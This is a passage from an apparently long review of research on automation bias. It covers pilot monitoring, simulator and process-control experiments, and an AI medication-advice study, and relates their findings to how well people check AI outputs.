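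They described these explanations as "somewhat speculative" and did not discuss the deviations with the crews. But the third reason closely matches the attention model. It may apply even more strongly to people who check AI outputs, because many of them never learn whether an answer they approved was wrong.

The study also shows that accident figures alone can be misleading evidence that poor monitoring causes accidents. Dismukes and Berman cite an NTSB review of major airline accidents attributed to crew error, which found inadequate monitoring or challenging in 84% of them. But Berman recorded at least one monitoring deviation on each of his 60 flights, all of which landed safely. The comparison is rough, because the NTSB was presumably counting more serious lapses, but it suggests that a lapse usually matters only when something else also goes wrong. In a closer analysis of 31 flights,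 89% of deviations had no visible consequence beyond weakening a safeguard, and 8.5% put the aircraft in an undesirable state, such as flying at the wrong speed.

Sometimes several safeguards fail together. In 2005 the crew of a Helios Airways Boeing 737 overlooked a wrongly set pressurisation switch during preflight procedures and missed it again on two checklists. They then mistook the cabin-altitude warning for a different alarm and lost consciousness as the aircraft climbed. All 121 people on board died.

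Berman was the only observer, so nobody could test whether another would have recorded the same deviations. He judged where pilots were looking from the direction of their heads, and he sometimes missed things while taking notes. Every crew had automation, so there was no unaided group for comparison, and most of the deviations were lapses in procedure that may have had nothing to do with trusting a machine. A pilot who accepted a correct reading without thinking could also look the same as one who had checked it.

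Crews seem to catch more errors in simulators than on real flights. Dismukes and Berman cite a simulator study in which crews detected and dealt with 63% of errors, whereas on Berman's flights only 18% of deviations were corrected by anyone. They attribute the gap partly to having counted even trivial deviations, and partly to the pressures of real flights, which simulators don't fully reproduce. If those pressures are an important reason for the gap, simulator experiments may underestimate how often pilots miss errors at work.

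## Flight-simulator experiments

A simulator lets researchers make the automation fail on purpose and record how each person responds, though crews may be more careful there than on a real flight. In a 1998 simulator study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, every pilot shut down an engine because of a false fire warning.

### The false fire warning

The pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. At one point they received a message that an engine was on fire, while the engine's other instruments showed nothing wrong. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that "virtually all" of the pilots shut down the engine, even though the researchers had reminded them of five other indicators of an engine fire while they were preparing to fly. It also reports that, in a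 questionnaire afterwards, the pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

The pilots could state the right rule but did not apply it. Telling people like them to check other instruments would teach them nothing new.

When the pilots described how they had reached their decisions, 67% recalled supporting fire indications that had not been there. They may have glanced at the instruments and seen what they expected after reading the message, as Dismukes and Berman thought pilots do with a familiar switch. Or they may never have looked, and later remembered the signs that usually accompany a fire. Either way, asking the pilots would not have uncovered the mistake. The Royal Majesty's chief officer may have misremembered his position checks in the same way.

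The flights also included automation failures that no alert announced, and pilots missed these up to 55% of the time.

Each pilot met only one fire warning, so the figure for it needs careful interpretation. Fire is among the most urgent problems a cockpit message can report, and pilots might be more sceptical of a false message about a fuel pump, for example. Pilots in a simulator also expect researchers to stage emergencies, so they have less reason than usual to suspect a false alarm. Aviation Today suggests another possibility, that a pilot who has not followed events closely may doubt his own grasp of the situation more than he trusts the computer.

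The study also had no unaided group, so it can't show how many pilots would have shut down the engine without the message. Aviation Today mentions a separate study that comes closer to a comparison. In that study, 75% of crews whose checklist equipment automatically sensed the aircraft's condition shut down an engine, compared with 25% of crews with paper checklists.

### Eighty students, with and without an aid

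Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick made the missing comparison, between people with and without an automated aid, in an experiment with 80 students. The students did a simplified flying task on a screen divided into four. In one quarter, they used a joystick to keep a circle on a moving target, which took the most constant attention. Another quarter showed a map, and they had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point. A third showed four gauges, and they had to respond within ten seconds if any of them entered a red zone. For half of the students, the last quarter displayed messages from the automated aid, which announced events and recommended what to do.

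Skitka reports enough figures to work out where the students with the aid gained and where they lost:

| What the aid did | Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Gave a false instruction | 6 | 2.08 | About 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it, a gap that meets the strictest test of over-reliance. Skitka's discussion gives the aided students' accuracy on these events as 65%, but missing 2.44 of six means 59% accuracy. The 65% looks like a mix-up with the share of false instructions they followed, which averaged 3.92 of six. Only one student followed none of the false instructions, and 23% followed all six, although every student with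 the aid correctly recalled afterwards that the gauges were always accurate.

The "about 6" in the table is the unaided students' total minus the other rows. This result is not impressive, because they had no false instructions to follow.

Despite these errors, people scored better overall with the aid. It added about 11 correct responses on the events where it was right and removed about six on the events where it was wrong. At those rates, it would stop being worth having if it failed on more than about one event in five, or if errors made when it failed did more than about 1.8 times as much damage as other errors. These thresholds are rough, because the rates would probably change with a worse aid. Someone who read only the error figures might remove an aid that was helping, but the totals alone might not reveal that people had largely stopped catching its mistakes.

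A student who obeyed every message would have scored 88. Students who were also supposed to watch the gauges scored 88.67. They caught some of the aid's failures, but they also got about five events wrong where the aid was right, so their own judgment added almost nothing to the total. People who check an AI's outputs could likewise add little, and an organisation that measures only the accuracy of the final decisions can't tell careful checking from routine approval.

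Students with the aid were no better at keeping the circle on target than students without it, and they said the experiment was just as difficult and that they had worked just as hard. These results gave no sign that checking the gauges less saved them effort.

Skitka found that students who gave higher estimates of how often the aid gave false instructions followed fewer of those instructions (a correlation of −0.44). She describes this the other way round, as if people who thought the aid more reliable made fewer errors, but her measure was the estimated rate of failure. Perhaps doubt made some students check, but it is equally possible that the students who checked found more false instructions and therefore reported more.

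### Automation that fails at a steady rate

Skitka's students had the same aid throughout, but Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) varied how consistently the automation worked, to see whether steady performance makes people complacent. They drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment, in which people form a fixed view of something when they first encounter it and don't revise that view as long as it keeps behaving the same way.

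*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report for the US Navy, describes the procedure. Twenty-four adults each did three tasks at once: they steered a circle onto a target, moved fuel between tanks, and supervised software that watched four gauges. Sixteen gauge faults occurred every ten minutes. The software normally turned on a red light and corrected the fault. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the fault and press a key.

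The software's reliability was constant for half of the participants. The software caught 14 of the 16 faults (87.5%) for some of them and nine (56.25%) for the rest. For the other half, reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes, so the average was the same for both halves.

The two groups' detection rates did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes. In every ten-minute period after that, participants with variable software detected more of the faults that the software missed. Overall, they detected 82% of these faults, while participants with constant software detected 33%. Low skill can't explain the 33%, because both groups had detected most faults when they did the gauge task by hand during practice.

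Among participants whose software had constant reliability, those whose software missed seven faults every ten minutes were no better at catching them than those whose software missed two. This is hard to explain as sensible allocation of attention, since participants with the worse software had much more to gain from looking at the gauges. It also suggests that seeing failures is not enough to keep people alert. Participants with the worse software caught one in three of its failures, so they must have noticed a couple every ten minutes, yet they continued to miss most failures.

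If the detection rates held at both levels of reliability, the effect on the whole system was large:

| Software | Faults the software caught, of 16 | Faults the person added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 87.5% | 14 | 0.7 | 14.7 |
| Constant, 56.25% | 9 | 2.3 | 11.3 |
| Variable, during a 56.25% period | 9 | 5.7 | 14.7 |

On these figures, an alert person with poor software did as well as an inattentive person with much better software. If the result also applies to the "reliance drills" that Bengio and colleagues suggest for staff, drills at a steady, predictable rate might be less effective than irregular ones. No one has shown this for people who check AI, and the experiment varied real failures, not drills.

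For the last 20 minutes, the researchers turned the software off and changed nothing else. Participants who had worked with constant software then detected more faults than before, but still fewer than the other participants.

Parasuraman and colleagues told participants to focus on steering and fuel, because the gauge task would be automated, but also to supervise the automation and deal with anything it missed. Moray and Inagaki could fairly object that a participant who rarely looked at the gauges was arguably following the first half of these instructions. However, everyone received the same instructions, so the instructions can't explain the gap between 33% and 82%.

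When people only had to supervise the gauges, they detected nearly all of the failures, and the software's consistency made no difference. In another experiment in the Navy report, software took over one of participants' three tasks for ten minutes. They did better at steering and at watching the gauges, although the improvement on the gauges faded with practice. Automation let them give more attention to the tasks they still had to do themselves.

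Software that misses two faults every ten minutes is much worse than anything an airline would accept, so Molloy and Parasuraman later ran an experiment in which the automation failed only once. People were more likely to miss that failure when they had other tasks and when it came late in the session. A single failure is closer to what pilots face, and it removes the worry that people miss failures only because an experiment produces so many. But each session then gives only one detection or one miss, which makes it hard to say much about any individual.

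### Putting the gauges in plain view

In these experiments the contrary evidence was on the screen, but people had to look for it. In Skitka's written scenarios, described earlier, students did not have to look for it, and they had to answer questions about what each source recommended before they could go on. These students showed no overall preference for the computer.

The students did consider the consequences of being wrong. In the car scenario, one source indicated that the engine was overheating and the other indicated no problem. Students who imagined themselves in a safe neighbourhood tended to pull over whichever source gave the warning, even the less reliable one. Those who imagined a dangerous neighbourhood had no clear preference. In the reactor scenario, students favoured a shutdown more strongly when an overheating core could release radioactivity than when it posed no threat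 to health.

Skitka calls this an "action bias", and says that people act on unreliable information. The word "bias" may be too harsh. Suppose that a computer that is right 80% of the time reports an overheating reactor, and gauges that are right 90% of the time report that all is well. If overheating was as likely as not beforehand, and the two sources make their mistakes independently, the chance that the reactor is overheating is

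(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31.

The gauges are probably right, but shutting down is still the better choice if ignoring a real fault would be more than about 2.25 times as bad as shutting down needlessly. It surely would be if the fault released radioactivity. Overheating is rare, which raises the threshold, but a cautious operator could follow the less reliable source without making a reasoning error.

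The pilots in the 1998 study thought afterwards that leaving the engine running would have been the cautious choice, so caution does not explain their actions very well.

Skitka found the scenario results encouraging. If people do not discount the gauges once they have taken them in, designers may be able to prevent errors by making the gauges as noticeable as the computer's messages. She thought remedies would have been very difficult to find if people did discount them. But the scenarios also removed time pressure and competing tasks, so they show how people choose after they have checked the gauges, whereas the hard part for the pilots was checking them during a flight.

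No personality trait she tested predicted in all three scenarios whether students would follow the computer. Students who followed it more often were slightly more closed-minded in the aircraft scenario, less tolerant of ambiguity in the car scenario, and keener on order in the reactor scenario. The results therefore give little help to employers who hope to select people who resist automation bias.

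### Military pilots choosing between a person and an AI

In *Confiance et biais d'automatisation*, Marchand, Maille and colleagues (2024) examined whether older findings about automation still apply to AI. The participants, all men, were 37 French student military pilots, aged 20 to 28, and 37 experienced military pilots and navigators, aged 29 to 46. Each imagined flying an attack on a ground target close to friendly troops, with advice from a soldier on the ground who directs aircraft to targets and from an autonomous drone with AI.

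In each of 64 trials, the participant saw a description of the target and two satellite images of different places, one from each adviser. The researchers had matched the images so that neither looked more like the target. A label gave each adviser's reliability as 20%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and the participant had five seconds to choose.

| More reliable adviser | Students choosing the human | Experienced aircrew choosing the human |
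|---|---|---|
| The human | 76% | 89% |
| Neither | 60% | 71% |
| The AI | 37% | 28% |

Both the experienced aircrew and the students mostly followed the more reliable adviser, but they did so more readily when it was the human. When the advisers were equally reliable, the experienced aircrew clearly preferred the human. The students' preference was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference between the groups. Marchand and colleagues had predicted the opposite for experienced aircrew, because earlier research had found older and more experienced people more inclined to favour automation.

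This is evidence against the idea that people always assume a machine is the better judge. The students in Dzindolet and colleagues' photograph experiment expected a machine to make far fewer errors than a person, so the belief evidently depends on the machine, the person and the job. The experienced aircrew may have preferred what they knew, since they had flown this kind of mission for real and the AI drone belonged to an imagined future air force. The groups differed in age, experience and familiarity, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences.

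Marchand and colleagues claim too much when they conclude that automation bias was absent. Participants had no raw data to check either adviser against, and neither image was the right answer. The experiment measured which adviser they would rather believe, while automation bias concerns whether people look for evidence beyond the advice. A pilot could prefer a human to an AI and still accept the AI's errors when it is the only adviser available.

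### Real pilots, staged failures

The strongest causal evidence here comes from the experiments with students and other volunteers. The missed events in Skitka's experiment and the detection rates in Parasuraman and colleagues' can only be due to the automation or its consistency, because nothing else differed systematically between the groups. The most realistic behaviour comes from the professional pilots in the 1998 study, which had no unaided comparison. They also made these errors, in a task that resembled their own work, so it is hard to dismiss the errors as a product of inexperience or boredom.

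The errors also recur in other experiments. In Skitka's experiment on crews, prompts and training, students still followed an average of 3.25 of six false instructions. Researchers have studied similar errors with aids that advise pilots on icing and diversions.

Two artificial features of these experiments probably bias their estimates of reliance in opposite directions. Staged failures are far more frequent than real ones, which should make participants more suspicious than they would be at work, so the experiments may understate how much a pilot relies on a system that has worked for years. But the experiments may also overstate reliance, because professionals might be more careful when they have longer experience with the automation, procedures to follow, colleagues around them and a licence to protect. Participants had used the automation for only an hour or two and had none of the rest.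 We can't tell from the experiments which effect is stronger.

Real instruments also fail, so a pilot who sees a message and a gauge disagree has to decide which is faulty. Skitka removed that doubt by telling participants that the gauges were always accurate. Following the aid when it contradicted the gauges was therefore clearly an error, but the right answer was also easier to find than it often is in a cockpit.

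None of these experiments recorded exactly which information people consulted before following a false instruction, so their results don't distinguish people who ignored a gauge from people who looked at it without taking it in.

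## Process-control experiments

Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology have recorded which information people look at before they accept an aid's advice, which the flight-simulator experiments did not do. Their participants supervised AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system that hides each instrument reading until somebody clicks on it. Many participants who followed a wrong diagnosis had not opened the readings that would have exposed it, but others had opened all of them.

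### Counting the checks

AutoCAMS normally runs by itself and keeps oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within set ranges. Now and then something breaks, such as a valve or a sensor. In most versions, this is what happens next:

1. A red alarm light comes on, and the aid displays a diagnosis.
2. The person can check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow meters and graphs of recent values. Each reading stays visible for ten seconds.
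3. The person orders a repair, which takes 60 seconds. Until it is finished, somebody or something has to control the damaged system.
4. If the repair was the right one, the system goes back to running itself. If not, the alarm stays on and the person has to keep the system stable by hand until a correct repair is complete.

Meanwhile, the person also has to write down the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appears.

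In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) worked out in advance which checks each diagnosis required. The simplest faults required two readings, and moderately difficult ones required three or four. The hardest required two readings and two test interventions, because two different faults looked the same until someone ran a test. A person's checking score was the share of these steps completed before the first repair order, so someone who opened three of four necessary readings by then would score 75%.

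The score doesn't depend on whether the aid was right, so it avoids the circularity that Dekker and Hollnagel complained about. It also provides the kind of standard that Moray and Inagaki asked for, although it specifies only what a full check requires, not whether one is worth the effort. For many AI outputs, nobody could write a comparable list of what to check, because refuting a false claim in an essay might take one search or twenty.

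The participants were engineering students who had practised diagnosing faults by hand for about four hours. The researchers told them that the aid could fail and warned them to check it. They were therefore better prepared than the students in most of the flight-simulator experiments. A wrong repair also made extra work for them.

### The first wrong diagnosis

Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of the 24 participants in an early experiment followed a wrong diagnosis. Participants checked less than the diagnoses required, and following the wrong diagnosis was associated with low checking. Those who had encountered wrong diagnoses during training checked more than those who had received only a warning, but this experience did not remove the problem completely.

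*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reported a much worse result in a companion study, where 17 of 23 participants (74%) followed the first wrong diagnosis they met. None of them had seen a wrong diagnosis in training, which may explain part of the difference, but with groups this small, some of it could be chance.

About 80% of the 17 people who followed the wrong diagnosis had not opened all the readings they needed. They had also checked less during the first nine faults, which the aid diagnosed correctly, opening 49% of the relevant readings on average, compared with 89% for those who later caught the error. This difference is hard to dismiss as hindsight, because the researchers measured the checking before the aid gave a wrong diagnosis.

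Neither experiment shows how people would have done without the aid. Manzey and colleagues made that comparison with 56 students, 14 of whom diagnosed every fault themselves. The other 42 received 18 correct diagnoses from the aid and then a wrong one, which 18 students (43%) followed. Of the 14 without the aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. This result meets the strictest test of over-reliance, this time for commission errors.

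The aid was still useful overall. On ordinary faults, students with the aid were right almost every time, compared with about 91% of the time for students without it. Students with the aid were also faster and reported less workload. On these figures, the aid would improve accuracy unless it was wrong more than about one time in five, which is close to the threshold in Skitka's experiment. This estimate assumes people would keep making the error as often as they did at the first failure, which is probably too pessimistic.

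### Opening the readings and missing the error

If commission errors came only from skipped checks, getting people to open the readings would prevent them. The logs suggest otherwise:

| Experiment | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Of these, had opened every necessary reading |
|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 17 of 23 | About 20% |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 18 of 42 | 11 |
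| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 11 of 88 | 5 |

Altogether, roughly four in ten of these errors came after a complete check.

Such a person might have understood the readings but trusted the aid more, which is strong automation bias. Manzey and colleagues looked for signs of this in how long people spent on each reading. While the aid was right, the students who would later miss its error took about as long per reading as the others. When the aid was wrong, those who caught the error slowed down sharply, as one would expect if they had noticed that something didn't fit. Those who missed it kept their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues concluded that these students had probably not noticed the contradiction, and compared this to inattentional blindness, in which people look straight at something and fail to see it.

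The timing was suggestive but not conclusive, so in the second experiment the researchers asked participants directly. The aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. The simulation stopped as soon as a participant accepted or rejected it, and the participant then had to say what the aid had proposed, which readings they had opened and how the critical readings compared. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had already reported this experiment in 2010, in *Misuse of automation*.

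Eleven of the 88 participants accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened everything they needed. Of the five who had, four could not correctly report what they had seen. The fifth knew about all the contrary evidence but couldn't give a clear reason for his decision. Among the 77 people who caught the error, only four failed to recall all the necessary readings they had checked.

Three of the four who misreported the readings said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, as the aid's wrong diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower. The pilots who remembered fire indications that had never appeared had made a similar mistake, but nobody knew where they had looked. In this experiment, the log shows that the true figure was on the screen.

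Manzey and colleagues thought it unlikely that people in the first experiment had interpreted the readings to fit the diagnosis, since they were well trained and the readings plainly contradicted it. The three false memories make such misinterpretation harder to rule out. People may have seen the value they expected, or they may have noticed the low value, disregarded it, and misremembered it after committing to the diagnosis. A questionnaire given after the decision can't distinguish these possibilities, and four people are too few to settle much.

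Whatever the mechanism, checking did not help these people. No persuasive argument had misled them, because the aid in AutoCAMS gives a diagnosis without reasons. An employer who audits AI overseers by recording whether they opened the cited source could therefore count some ineffective checks as effective.

### Learning from failures

The second experiment mainly tested how experience affects checking. Half of the 88 participants received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Within each half, some participants then received five correct diagnoses before the critical wrong one, and others received 20.

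| Correct diagnoses just before the critical failure | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Seeing the aid fail once cut the error rate by about three quarters. Everybody had already been warned that the aid was imperfect, so the experience evidently added something to the warning. In the first experiment, one in 14 students without an aid misdiagnosed the critical fault. People who had seen the aid fail once therefore seem to have done about as well as people with no aid, although the faults may not have been equally difficult.

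In the groups with the longer session, people who had experienced an early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings while the aid was working, and the others opened 92.0%. This gap looks small compared with the difference in errors. Perhaps the early failure also made people read more attentively, which a count of clicks would not measure.

After the early failure, people's stated trust in the aid dropped sharply, then rose over the next 15 to 20 correct diagnoses, though it never reached the level of the group that had seen no failure. Their checking stayed nearly complete throughout. Reichenbach and colleagues concluded that a failure affects behaviour for longer than it affects trust. Someone relying on the trust ratings would have expected the benefit to wear off within two hours.

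These results give mixed support to the attention model, in which uneventful experience makes people more trusting and less careful. Trust rose with each block of correct diagnoses, but people did not check the necessary readings significantly less, and they made no more errors after 20 correct diagnoses than after five. In the first experiment, people opened fewer readings over time, but they dropped only those that were useful but not necessary. Manzey and colleagues describe this as learning to check efficiently. They also point out that in real work these effects develop over months or years, so a couple of hours may be too short for carelessness to set in.

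Experiencing a failure seems to teach people about that particular kind of failure. In the companion study by Bahner and colleagues, half of the participants trained with an aid that failed to raise the alarm for two of ten faults. The others trained with a faultless aid and were only warned that it might fail. Later, in the two minutes before each fault, the first group opened 19.1 readings a minute, compared with 14.4 for the others. When the aid next missed a fault, 18% of the first group overlooked it, compared with 80% of the others.

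Their checking of diagnoses did not improve. Both groups opened about 60% of the relevant readings before ordering a repair, and both followed the wrong diagnosis about equally often. The aid gave that diagnosis for the last fault of the session, immediately after failing to sound an alarm for the previous fault. About four in five participants had spotted the missed fault themselves, but most of them still accepted the wrong diagnosis.

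In work from 2006, Bahner and colleagues found the opposite pattern. People who had encountered wrong diagnoses in training checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not look at the instruments more often when no alarm was on.

People apparently formed a separate opinion of each function, which would explain both results. A missed alarm is evidence that silence doesn't mean all is well, but it provides little evidence about the diagnoses, which in the companion study had all been correct up to then. Bahner and colleagues regard this separation as desirable because well-judged trust in a complicated system would distinguish between its functions. Earlier research by Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray had suggested that distrust of one function spreads to others, so people may not always judge functions separately.

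Bahner and colleagues recommend that trainees experience failures of every function they will have to supervise. This is harder to arrange for a language model than for a cockpit or plant aid, which has a short list of functions. A language model can invent a source, misread a real one, make an arithmetical error or leave out an important exception, and it is unclear which of these an overseer would treat as the same kind of failure. If people learn as narrowly about AI as they did about AutoCAMS, "reliance drills" that plant only invented sources might not teach them to catch misreadings.

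### Aids that do more of the work

Manzey and colleagues also varied how much the aid did. One version gave only a diagnosis, another added a list of actions for the person to take, and the most automated version carried out the whole repair once the person confirmed the diagnosis.

The most automated aid gave the best results while it was right. Its users took 20.9 seconds on average to identify a fault, compared with about 28 seconds for users of the other two, although all three aids displayed the same diagnosis at the same moment. They were faster partly because they checked less. On simple faults, all three groups made nearly all of the necessary checks. On the hardest faults, which required test interventions, users of the most automated aid tended to open the readings but skip the interventions, as one would expect if people check less when checks take more effort.

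Yet users of the most automated aid were no more likely to follow the wrong diagnosis. Five of the 14 did so, compared with six of the 14 who received only a diagnosis and seven of the 14 who also received a list of actions.

Other research has found that more automation does more harm when it fails. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 study by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice on the wings or tail. When the information was wrong, pilots did worse with an aid that identified the icing than with no aid, and worse still with one that also recommended a response. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, cites a meta-analysis with the same pattern and sums it up as "the higher the tree, the harder it falls". He also describes an experiment with a simulated robotic arm. After six successful trials, wrong coordinates sent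 the arm towards a table. People who had been steering along a guidance line coped nearly as well as people with no automation, while those who had left the steering to an autopilot did much worse.

The AutoCAMS result is weak evidence against this pattern. With 14 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a considerable difference. The three aids also differed only in what happened after the diagnosis, and people had to check the diagnosis itself. Similarly, an AI that drafts a reply and an AI that also sends it may be equally misleading about the facts, even if the second gives the overseer less reason to stay involved.

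### A wrong aid and a missing aid

*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) used another process-control simulation to compare what happens when an aid fails by giving wrong advice or by giving no advice. Participants with an aid first worked through several trials in which it was always right. Then, without warning, the aid disappeared for one group and gave wrong advice to another. A control group never had an aid.

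When the aid was right, people diagnosed faults faster and more accurately and found the work easier. Wrong advice and missing advice both reduced these gains, but missing advice mainly made people slower and lowered their accuracy much less than wrong advice did.

Most of the loss of accuracy must have come from the wrong advice itself, because losing the aid hurt less than being misled by it. If the main problem were that people who work with an aid lose track of the system or get out of practice, and so cannot diagnose a fault themselves, losing the aid should have hurt about as much. The first experiment by Manzey and colleagues supports this conclusion, because students who went back to working by hand were no worse at diagnosing faults than before, and were faster.

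The comparison is inherently uneven because people know when their aid has vanished and can start diagnosing, whereas wrong advice looks just like right advice. A missing aid therefore differs from an alarm that silently fails, which people can overlook as easily as they overlooked the faults in AutoCAMS. Wickens and colleagues recommend that aids indicate when they are less confident. An AI that answers questions could similarly express uncertainty or decline to answer, and their result suggests that overseers would cope better with that than with a confident mistake.

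### AI support in a simulated chemical plant

In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested AI support for control-room work using a simulator of a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. They divided 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, into four groups of 23. The first group had a basic alarm system and paper procedures. The second had alarms sorted by priority, the third also had its procedures on screen, and the fourth had all of this plus an AI system that detected faults early, described the likely consequences and listed steps for recovery. The analysis covered 87 of the 92 participants.

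Each participant dealt with three emergencies. In the two easier ones, which concerned the pressure in a methanol tank, people with AI support reacted sooner, restored the pressure faster and set off fewer alarms than the group with on-screen procedures. In the second emergency, their settings were also more accurate. The proportion of people who failed to bring the plant under control did not differ significantly between the groups in either of these emergencies.

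In the hardest emergency, people had to stop a reactor from overheating while alarms flooded in. The AI group acknowledged more alarms, but its error rate was not significantly different from that of the group without AI. Amazu and colleagues also fitted two statistical models to everyone's behaviour, and the models disagree about which support worked best:

| Support | Estimated chance of success, Bayesian network | Estimated chance of success, logistic regression |
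|---|---|---|
| Basic alarms, paper procedures | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Prioritised alarms, paper procedures | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Prioritised alarms, on-screen procedures | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| The same, with AI support | 0.31 | 0.45 |

The regression treats the four groups as steps on a single scale, so it can't easily represent support that helps in one emergency and hinders in another. The Bayesian network can do this more easily, but it estimates each figure from only about 20 people. The plain comparison of error rates is easier to trust. It shows one significant improvement in the hardest emergency, which came from prioritising the alarms.

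Amazu and colleagues warn against over-relying on AI support, but they describe no condition in which its advice was wrong. Their study can't show whether people reacted faster because they had better information or because they followed the AI's suggestions without checking them, since both would look the same as long as the suggestions were right.

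## Experiments in which an AI explains a wrong answer

Khanna and colleagues asked 257 medical students to choose medications with help from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model whose advice was right 73.4% of the time. About half of the students also saw the AI's reasons. Compared with advice alone, seeing the reasons raised students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the advice was wrong.

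The students, at a large Chinese teaching hospital, each worked through 15 cases from a bank of exam questions, with five possible drugs for each case. They had answered 61.7% of similar questions correctly without AI, so the AI was more accurate on average. In one explanation, the AI compared a 68-year-old heart patient's blood results with target values, described a statin as a first-line drug for such patients, and argued that a second drug could wait. The students could see the blood results, but they could judge the argument only if they knew the treatment guidelines.

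These students had more reason to be careful than the undergraduates in Skitka's experiment. The researchers warned them that the advice could be wrong, paid them more for better answers and revealed the right answer after each case.

### How explanations shifted belief

Before and after seeing the advice, students in this experiment divided 100 percentage points among the five drugs according to how likely each was to be right. "Accuracy" means the share of points they gave to the right drug, not the share of right choices. When the advice was right, accuracy averaged 87.4% without an explanation and 93.7% with one. When the advice was wrong, it averaged 14.3% without an explanation and 9.4% with one.

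A student who knew nothing and ignored the advice would have given each drug 20%. Students who saw wrong advice were below that level even without an explanation, so the advice probably caused most of the harm and the explanation added to it. Some of these questions may also have been misleading even without the advice. The 4.9 points are the difference between explained and unexplained advice, so they do not measure over-reliance in the strictest sense, which requires a comparison with unaided answers.

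The effect depended on whether the student's first choice agreed with the AI:

| Student's first choice | AI's advice | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Explanations mattered mostly when the student and the AI disagreed and one of them was right. In those cases, they moved the student about 14 points towards the AI, whichever was right.

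### The persuasiveness model

Khanna and colleagues explain this pattern with a model of how people update their beliefs. Suppose a student gives the recommended drug a probability *p* before seeing the advice. Let *μ* be the AI's accuracy, here 0.73, and assume that a wrong AI is equally likely to name any of the other four drugs. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then gives the odds that the recommended drug is right:

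odds after advice = *p* / (1 − *p*) × 4*μ* / (1 − *μ*) × *ψ*

The middle factor is about 10.8. The last factor, *ψ*, is the persuasiveness weight. It equals 1 when there is no explanation and exp(*λq*) when there is one, where *q* is the quality of the explanation as the student perceives it, from 0 to 1, and *λ* is how strongly the student responds to quality.

A student who gave the recommended drug a 10% chance should raise that to about 55% after seeing the bare advice. If an explanation doubles the weight of the advice (*ψ* = 2), the student raises it to about 71% instead. A language model writes an explanation to fit the answer it has given, so Khanna and colleagues assume that explanations of wrong answers are, on average, as convincing as explanations of right ones. Under that assumption, the extra 16 points are unjustified. They would be reasonable if good explanations came mainly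 with right answers.

They did not measure perceived quality, so this is an assumption. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) supports it. In that study, 308 people rated how well an AI had justified its answers. On a seven-point scale, explanations without sources averaged 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong.

One can also run the model in reverse, using a student's beliefs before and after the advice to calculate how accurate the AI would have to be to justify the change. For example, a student who moves from 30% to 85% has reacted as if the AI were about 77% accurate. (The paper puts this accuracy at 85%, which does not follow from its own formula.) When given explanations, students reacted as if the AI were 88.2% accurate when its advice was right and 79.2% accurate when it was wrong. In the check-or-accept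 calculation, an overseer who believed an AI was 88% accurate when it was really 73% accurate would stop checking.

The explanations had less effect than these figures suggest. Without explanations, the implied accuracy was 83.9% for right advice and 75.8% for wrong advice. Averaged over all the advice, it was about 86% with explanations and 82% without, so most of the excess trust was present without them. Implied accuracy is also not quite the same as trust, because a student who sees the name of a drug and remembers the guideline will change their mind sharply, whatever they think of the AI.

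When the AI was wrong, explanations also raised students' average certainty from 0.840 to 0.886, on a scale from 0.2 (all five drugs equally likely) to 1 (complete certainty).

Half of the students saw a single recommendation, and the other half saw the AI's top two choices with a percentage for each. Khanna and colleagues had expected the percentages to make students more cautious. They report the opposite, because explanations of wrong advice cost 6.6 points with percentages and 3.1 points without. But the levels tell a different story:

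| Format of wrong advice | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| Two choices with percentages | 18.2% | 11.6% |

Students who saw percentages and an explanation did slightly better than students who saw a single recommendation and no explanation. The percentages seem to have protected students somewhat, and the explanations removed much of that protection. The difference between the two losses is small enough that it could be due to chance.

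### When explanations are worth having

At the AI's actual accuracy, the gains outweighed the losses:

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 = 3.3 points

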